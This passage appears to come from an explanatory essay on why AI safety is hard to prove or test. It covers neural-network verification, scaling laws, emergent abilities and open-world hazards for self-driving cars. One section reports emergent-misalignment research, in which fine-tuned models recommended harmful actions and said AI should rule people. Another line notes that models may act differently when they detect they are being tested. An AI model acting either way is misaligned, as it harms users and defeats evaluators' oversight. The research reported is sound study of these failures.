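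A checker may also reject every program it can't prove harmless. The theorem allows this, because such a checker turns away some harmless programs, and the theorem rules out only a checker that classifies every program correctly. A checker that rejected everything would never approve a harmful program, so a checker must also be judged by how many useful programs it approves. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty can't be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the theorem.

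Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a less formal argument about particular systems. They claim that no intelligent agent can know the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the agent would behave safely, the agent could run it on itself and know the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such algorithm exists. But a safety check doesn't have to find the exact result. A novice can know that a chess program will make only legal moves without following its calculation. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that a generally intelligent agent isn't confined to a list of legal moves. The conclusion would then depend on how engineers build the agent, which the argument leaves open.

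### The cost of proof

Proofs about particular neural networks are therefore possible, but finding them may take too much computation. *Formal verification* of a network means proving that its outputs have a given property for every input in a given range, or finding a counterexample. Testing usually can't prove the property because the range contains far more inputs than anyone can try.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give a bad answer between any two tested points.

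Each of the 45 networks contained 300 *ReLUs*, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Specifying which of the two each unit is doing reduces the network to linear equations and makes it easy to analyse. But with *n* units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is *NP-complete*, which places it in a large family of problems for which people can check a proposed solution quickly but have found no method that always finds one quickly.

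NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the program Reluplex avoided checking most of the combinations. It put off deciding whether each unit was active or inactive, and settling about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the rest. Earlier specialised tools could handle networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for example, that the 42 networks tested would never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. A different property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

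Researchers have since made these networks a standard test for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annual contest had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets, and its rules allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which had originally taken days to solve.

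The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, while the largest AI models have up to trillions. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because a narrow question about a big network can be easier than a broad question about a small one. Some of the problems for the image classifier allowed only one pixel to change. The *transformers* in the contest (the type of network behind current language models) had only two or three layers, and their designers kept them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In the safeNLP problems, which concern chatbots, the verified part is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns sentences into lists of numbers for the classifier, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

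Some developers train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report 60,000 verification tasks on six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. The verifier, the overall winner of the 2026 contest, ran out of time on 2,994 tasks (5%), including 14% of those for one network. Two of the networks had to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness scale, and they classified only about 57% of unaltered pictures correctly. The verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for about 35%. These results are for pictures in only ten categories, so they give little reason to expect complete proofs about a large general-purpose model soon.

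### What a successful proof covers

A proof shows that a network meets its *specification*, the written statement of what it should do, but the specification can be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A specification can also leave out something that matters. One set of problems in the 2026 contest concerned a network that finds objects in pictures. The network passes if at least one of the boxes it draws still identifies the right object after the picture changes slightly, so it could pass while marking objects that aren't there.

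The proof is also about a mathematical version of the network. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds numbers, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this rounding can change the result in borderline cases. Verifiers can also have bugs. The contest includes problems with known answers to catch them, and it deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

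Any claim about safety in the world also needs a model of the environment, which may be incomplete. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision. In another set of problems from 2026, the verifier has to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The problems represent the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate its equations of motion. A successful proof shows that the controller would stabilise a drone that moved exactly as that network predicts. Only flight data can show how closely a real drone matches those predictions.

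## What training and testing leave unknown about learned systems

Developers can prove little about a large language model, so they rely mostly on measurement. Before an expensive training run, they train smaller models and extrapolate from the results. After the run, they test the finished model. These methods work well for the model's average error over a large body of text, but less well for particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, and for habits, such as giving honest advice.

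### Forecasting the average error

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Developers average the loss over many tokens.

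A *scaling law* is a formula that relates this average to the size of the model and the amount of training text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

$$L(N,D)=\epsilon+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant *ε* is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other constants come from fitting the formula to small models. If *α* were 0.3, for example, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the middle term. A developer can use the formula to calculate the loss for a planned model size and amount of text before paying for the run.

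In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic compare a model's average loss to the climate and a specific ability to the daily weather, because seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. A model can suddenly get much better at three-digit sums while its average loss barely changes, because those sums make up a tiny part of all text. The researchers argue that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment and so encourages companies to build them, even though the companies can't tell in advance what the models will be able to do.

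Forecasting the loss still takes care. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried four settings for each model size, they could see no law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also describe an expensive mistake in which an influential study led companies to train several early language models on too little text. The study had concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than training text, but a later study found that the two should grow at the same rate.

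### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues collected cases in which a specific ability improved abruptly as models grew. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, guessing would score 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

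*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the main version of the test. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed changing these in a new model of about the same size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without those changes.

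Wei and colleagues warned that the model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. They reported that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models with a different architecture.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes *L* steps, each with probability *p* of being right, and the model scores a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a point is

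$$p^{L}$$

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises only from 8 to 9.5, but the chance of completing the task rises more than fivefold. A plot of only the chance of completion for a few models of very different sizes would show a jump.

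Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes right. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

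Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps of a real task are rarely independent, so the formula is only approximate. Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the models' scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to score. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. The model's probability for the right option can rise steadily, but the score changes only when that option overtakes the others.

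A person who needs the whole task done still sees a jump, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is more useful to a forecaster, who can track the chance of getting each step right and work out when the whole task will become feasible.

### Where the dispute stands

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports that emergence could partly result from plotting too few models. With more models, several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and researchers could often forecast the steep part from models that were only slightly better than chance. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test rose sharply once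 the training loss fell below a certain level. This happened even under the Brier score, which gives credit for moving towards the right answer.

Chance during training also causes jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which small models were trained on addition hundreds of times, changing only the *random seed*, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used numbers of 40 digits. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one model of each size could therefore see performance rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on the seeds.

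Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure. They found two groups again when they replaced the last layers of a 500-million-parameter language model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. A model three times as large scored at about chance level or better every time. Full-size training runs cost too much for anyone to have repeated one often enough to know whether the largest models vary in this way. If they do, forecasters should give a probability that the next model will have an ability, even when they are nearly certain what its loss will be.

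Estimates of how many abilities can be forecast differ widely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, performance jumped, got worse as the models improved, or was too noisy to show a trend. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) forecast scores on 12 popular benchmarks (standard tests) for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit the forecasting formula. The forecasts were wrong by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

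These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained their own models with a consistent recipe and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so they were extrapolating abilities that had already begun to appear. An ability that none of the small models has is the hardest to predict, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate.

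van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to extract information from those zeros. They gave small models hints, for example by showing them part of a worked solution, so that the models got some answers right. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They fitted one formula to both and then set the help to zero. In one series of models, they used those trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. The forecast came within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%, while the standard method was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

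This weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it requires someone to have chosen the ability and written problems with solutions beforehand, or to have a stronger model that can supply the help. Developers have no such problems for an ability they haven't thought of. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training after the main run can also change what a model does well, even if the computing power used in the main run stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite earlier studies in which carefully chosen scoring removed some but not all of the irregularity.

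### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People who forecast the whole field have to guess what several companies will build and how well it will work, so they can't rely on a formula fitted to one company's models. Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that both experts and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of prediction) have tended to expect too little progress. In September 2025, the institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on the benchmarks MMLU, MATH (competition mathematics) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

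The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes its panel's median forecasts as low, but the panelists disagreed a lot. A quarter of the superforecasters expected the best AI system to score at least 60% by 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems.

Forecasts were more accurate in another survey, which asked people at the start of 2025 to predict scores for the end of that year. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by the research institute Epoch AI, the median forecast was basically right for RE-Bench (AI research engineering) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), and fairly close for OSWorld (operating a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults). It was 20 points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Epoch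 AI looked at some respondents' reasons and suggested that these respondents had paid too little attention to the existing trend and too much to how hard the exercises seemed.

A handful of questions can't establish how good these forecasters are, and their errors aren't independent, because one surprising model can move several benchmarks at once. But the large errors were all in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panel members revised their expectations of AI's impact upwards between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, which suggests they noticed this pattern.

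### Narrow training with broad effects

All of these forecasts were about how well a system would do something people wanted it to do. People have even less practice forecasting a system's habits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues described a habit that nobody had tried to create. "Emergent" in the title refers to a side effect of training, not to the model's size.

The researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of examples. In about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code containing a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave *misaligned* answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended harmful actions, and others declared that AI should rule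 over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Fine-tuning might damage a model whatever the examples contain, so the researchers also trained copies on secure code, and these did not become broadly misaligned. In the most informative control, the code was still insecure, but the user asked for insecure code to use in a security course. This largely eliminated the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) observes that the text in this set is nearly identical to the text in the original insecure-code set but implies a different intention.

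Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues mixed them into a list of possible results and asked AI safety researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Emergent misalignment is a better example of an unknown unknown than most laboratory failures because its discoverers checked whether other specialists had expected it.

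Other teams have since found the effect in many models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. It also warns that using a different judge or a different cut-off for misalignment can substantially change the rate measured from the same answers. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Readers therefore can't tell from the 20% and 40.7% figures which model was affected more.

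One explanation is that the model learns from the examples what kind of author to imitate. An author who secretly supplies flawed code is probably malicious, and a malicious author would also give bad advice about other things. An author who writes flawed code for a security course need not be malicious, which fits the control result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this explanation by looking for a pattern of internal activity that represents a malicious character before any fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the misaligned share from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the share, and stronger additions raised it further, up to 45.4%.

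That is good evidence that the pattern plays a causal part in the models tested. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning activates a broad character when a narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the examples just as well, a question *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes as still open. Prediction has improved even without that explanation. The effect is stronger on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict these differences from the model's internal activity before the narrow training began, but only because somebody had already discovered what to look for.

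### What a passed test supports

A developer who had fine-tuned a model on flawed code and then tested only its programming would have found the flaws but missed any other changes in its behavior. Any test before release covers only a sample of the questions people might ask. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Ganguli and colleagues argue that some abilities, including harmful ones, may therefore remain unknown until a user happens to ask for them. They describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could steer it onto any subject. Testing it as a game would have covered only a small part of what it could do.

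A large test sample helps if future cases resemble it. A model can pass by relying on an association that holds in the test but fails elsewhere, as when an image classifier identifies cows by the grass around them. Testing it on more photographs of cows in fields won't reveal the problem. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a system must learn causes to perform well in new conditions, which requires both data from several settings and deliberate interventions, such as moving the cow to a beach.

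Small changes to a test can also affect the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies that used the same training text and some of the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the models in one study improved steadily as their loss fell, while in the other study performance rose and fell. The studies differed in details such as the design of the models and the number of answer choices. A score therefore describes how a model performed under one particular procedure, and anyone who uses it elsewhere has to argue that the differences don't matter.

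Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Wei and colleagues describe *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. On mathematical word problems, the technique helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. A tester who tried it on a small model and then stopped using it would have underestimated what a large model could do. Developers can rely on a low score on a test of dangerous abilities only to the extent that the testers tried as hard to bring out those abilities as later users will.

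A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so good test results would be weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

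## Why the conditions of use cannot all be listed

Developers wouldn't have to rely on samples if they could list every situation a system will meet and test it in each one. In a *closed world*, a list made beforehand can include every kind of object and event that can occur. Chess is an example, because its rules allow only six kinds of piece on 64 squares. In an *open world*, such as a city street, kinds of objects and events can occur that are not on any list made beforehand.

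Even a closed world, such as chess, can have too many cases to go through one by one. In an open world, some cases also involve things nobody thought to name. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) write in *2COOOL*, a paper introducing a workshop on unfamiliar road hazards, that most autonomous vehicles operate on a closed-world assumption, meaning that their designers expect whatever the vehicle meets to resemble its training data.

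### McCarthy's rowboat

In 1960, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program that would store common-sense knowledge as sentences in logic and deduce from them what to do. Such a program needs to know when an action will work. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy takes the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule for using a rowboat almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. The impossibility of listing every condition under which an action works is called the *qualification problem*.

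McCarthy uses an old puzzle to show why the conditions cannot all be listed. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. He imagines giving the puzzle to a dunce, who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle neither mentions nor excludes a bridge. If the setter rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and later that a sea monster might swallow it.

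Listing every condition an action depends on is different from the *frame problem*, though people often confuse the two. The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Rowing across a river doesn't alter the boat's capacity, but a program that reasons in logic can't simply assume that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines the problem as representing an action's effects without having to state its many obvious non-effects. The current version of the entry describes this technical problem as more or less solved. A program that has solved it can work out everything that rowing changes and still fail to consider whether the boat has a hole in it.

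McCarthy's remedy, *circumscription*, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply a leak, the program concludes that the boat is usable, and it withdraws that conclusion if someone later mentions a leak. McCarthy did not claim that this completes the list of conditions. He called the assumption a conjecture when it is applied to a real river bank, though it is safe in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned exists.

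His evidence is that people can always think of one more condition. That doesn't prove that every list must be incomplete, but it is persuasive for boats and seems at least as persuasive for cars.

### How conditions multiply

Suppose that designers did know every condition that matters, and that there were only 20 of them, such as the weather, the light and the distance to the car in front. If each can take five values, the number of combinations is

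$$5^{20}\approx 9.5\times10^{13}$$

Testing every combination at one per second would take about three million years. A computer simulating a million per second would take about three years, but with five more conditions it would take more than 9,000 years.

Situations also change from moment to moment. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes driving with three two-valued conditions: whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. These give 8 states and 56 possible changes from one state to another. In the recorded data, cars driving fast between intersections began to brake 2,870 times, but there were only two cases of a car driving fast through an intersection and beginning to brake while still going fast. Even with only eight states, the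 researchers had very little data on a moment that matters for safety.

Engineers don't have to handle every combination separately, because many call for the same response. The colour of the parked cars, for example, makes no difference to braking on a wet road. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the term *effective* size for the smaller number of situations that remain once engineers have merged those that don't need separate treatment.

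Merging similar situations safely requires knowing which differences matter. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). A person stands with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any good set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but an engineer who merged the two cases as "stop sign with pedestrian" would lose the detail that determines what the car should do.

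### The heavy tail

The stop-sign cases combine things that designers have already named, but Koopman argues that there are also a great many kinds of rare event that designers haven't named. A distribution of events has a *heavy tail* when it includes so many kinds of rare event that together they make up a large part of the risk.

In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cases. In both, cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about 10 times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs on average once every 100 billion miles, and testing reveals about 1% of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

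In 2018 Koopman left open which case the real world resembles. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide, and wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) only that such a distribution "could" defeat the simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more definite. He thinks that companies have discovered there are too many unusual cases to catch them all, and that collecting more training data will probably not solve the problem in the foreseeable future. But he adds that safety only ever required catching enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable.

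### Estimating what the list leaves out

Engineers can estimate how often unlisted kinds of event will occur without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked out the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, while, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts, they were trying to break the Enigma cipher. Suppose that engineers have recorded *N* events, and that $N_1$ of these are the only one of their kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is

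$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and 600 of them are of a kind seen once, the estimate is 600/10,000, or 6%.

This works because 600 of the 10,000 recorded events are each of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 9,999. So 6% of the recorded events were new compared with all the rest, and the next event should be new about as often.

The estimate also differs between Koopman's two cases, even though surprises occur at the same rate in both before any fixes. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind will have recurred by the end of testing, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be of a kind seen only once, so the estimate is 99%.

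The Good–Turing method also partly answers an objection by McCarthy. He considered the suggestion that a program could ignore sea monsters because they are improbable. He replied that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of sea monsters, so they have no set of possibilities to attach probabilities to. The method attaches a single probability to everything that isn't on the list. But it needs a record of earlier crossings, and it doesn't divide the 6% between sea monsters and leaks or show how much of it is dangerous.

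The method also assumes that the future resembles the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) formally treats the observations as a random sample from one unknown distribution. A fleet's record can break this assumption. If 50 cars report the same street festival, the record gains 50 events of one kind, and the estimate comes out too low. If the company moves from Phoenix to Minneapolis, the estimate still describes conditions in Phoenix.

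The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the events. Grouping dogs and cats together as "animal" leaves fewer events that are the only one of their kind, while describing every event in full makes each one unique and raises the estimate to 100%. Pal and colleagues show this with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and put more of the data into categories with too few examples to rely on. With even finer sorting, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples.

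They found the same 95% in a database of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and take this as evidence that the method is general. The agreement may only reflect how finely they divided two small data sets. A fleet operator would do better to choose categories that call for different driving, and to decide on them before counting.

### Changes after the list is made

A list made in 2015 of the things found on city streets would probably have left out rental electric scooters lying across the pavement. When a company expands to a new area, its list can also lack local customs. Koopman mentions chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces, the first day of school, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light goes green.

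The vehicles may change how people behave. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always brake for them, they may step into the road more readily, and even an excellent record of how people act around human drivers will mislead developers. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep monitoring vehicles in use and revise their assumptions when evidence contradicts them. In severe cases, they add, a company should be prepared to ground the fleet until it has fixed the problem.

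### The curse of rarity

Even a hazard on the list can be too rare for a system to learn. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this problem doesn't depend on there being many different kinds of rare hazard. If there were only one kind of dangerous event, already known to everyone, and it happened once in 100 million miles, engineers would still have very few examples of it.

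The name echoes the *curse of dimensionality*, the mathematician Richard Bellman's term for the way the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The curse of rarity comes from how neural networks learn. In each round, training takes a batch of examples and estimates the *gradient*, which is the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Uneventful driving teaches the network almost nothing about avoiding a crash, but it does add random noise to the estimate. Let *ρ* be the share of examples that carry useful information. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions,

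$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance (the amount of random scatter) of a gradient estimated from all the examples, and $\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$ is the variance of one estimated from only the informative examples. If one example in a million is informative, training on all of them makes the variance at least a million times larger, so the network needs at least a million times as much data to reach the same precision.

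The proof assumes that the size of an example's gradient doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are still random, so the factor of a million is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement. Whatever the exact factor, their argument implies that a car encounters fewer dangerous events as it becomes safer, and so has fewer of them to learn from.

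Rare events are much easier to deal with in a simple environment than on a street, where nobody has equations for calculating their effects. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) gives the example of offshore platforms, where engineers can calculate these effects because the whole system can be analyzed mathematically.

One remedy is to train only on the rare events. Liu and Feng warn in the 2022 version of their paper that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Deciding which events count as critical is a smaller version of the problem of listing the conditions of use, and they describe it as difficult and different for each task.

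### What ISO 21448 asks of engineers

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working camera that low sun has dazzled. Engineers call its subject the *safety of the intended functionality*. The standard sorts scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. These examples are invented:

| | The car copes | The car may cause harm |
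|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the scenario** | Light rain, after thorough testing | Low sun that dazzles a camera |
| **Engineers don't know the scenario** | A parade that the car happens to wait for | A parade that the car drives into |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises what the standard requires. Engineers must look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design and lead to a hazardous event. They must reduce the risk, verify that the system handles the known hazards, and search for unknown ones with methods such as simulation and randomised tests. Finally, they must show that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. This is more reasonable than requiring a complete list, because it allows some unknown hazards to remain.

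According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), engineers work in cycles, adding each triggering event they find to a growing catalogue of scenarios, and a 2019 revision of the standard added monitoring of vehicles in use. The paper also warns that if the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost too much, even when all the evidence about the known ones looks good. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise industry safety standards more broadly. They say the standards' terminology emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and assumes that a human is supervising the vehicle, neither of which suits a driverless car in an open world.

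Researchers are trying to make the search more efficient. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to generate difficult scenarios and another to criticise them, then run the scenarios in a simulator and use the scores to choose what to try next. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate ordinary traffic with dangerous manoeuvres made more frequent than in reality, then correct the resulting crash rate for the change. These methods can find combinations that no engineer had considered, but only among things the simulator can represent. A traffic model built from recorded driving may produce a new way for one car to cut in front of another, but it won't produce an animal such as a kangaroo unless someone has added it to the simulator.

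Unfamiliar events may also matter less than this effort suggests. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. This figure doesn't account for severity, so unusual events could still cause a larger share of the serious harm. But a company that tested only unusual cases would miss the conditions in which most of these crashes happened.

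### Why a narrower domain stays open

Suppose a company limits its cars to an operational design domain of "dry urban roads", which excludes snow, floods and motorways. If the restriction fixes three of the 20 conditions at one value each, the number of combinations falls by a factor of 125, to about 7.6 × 10¹¹.

The description "dry urban road" still covers only the kind of road and the weather, not everything that can happen there. A horse can get loose, or a mattress can fall off a van. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, uses a disco ball to explain the problem. Designers presumably specified "dry" to avoid slippery surfaces, but Koopman points out that spilled oil or sand can make a dry road slippery.

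The company could add "no loose horses" to the description, but an exclusion helps only if the operator or the car can tell when it applies. An operator can check the forecast for rain and keep the cars in the depot, but it cannot predict when a horse will be loose on the road, so the car has to recognise the horse when it meets one.

A physical barrier limits the conditions a vehicle can meet more than a description of those conditions does. On a private road inside a mine, the operator decides which vehicles and people may enter. This brings the environment closer to a closed world, though rocks can still fall on the road.

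### General rules for unlisted cases

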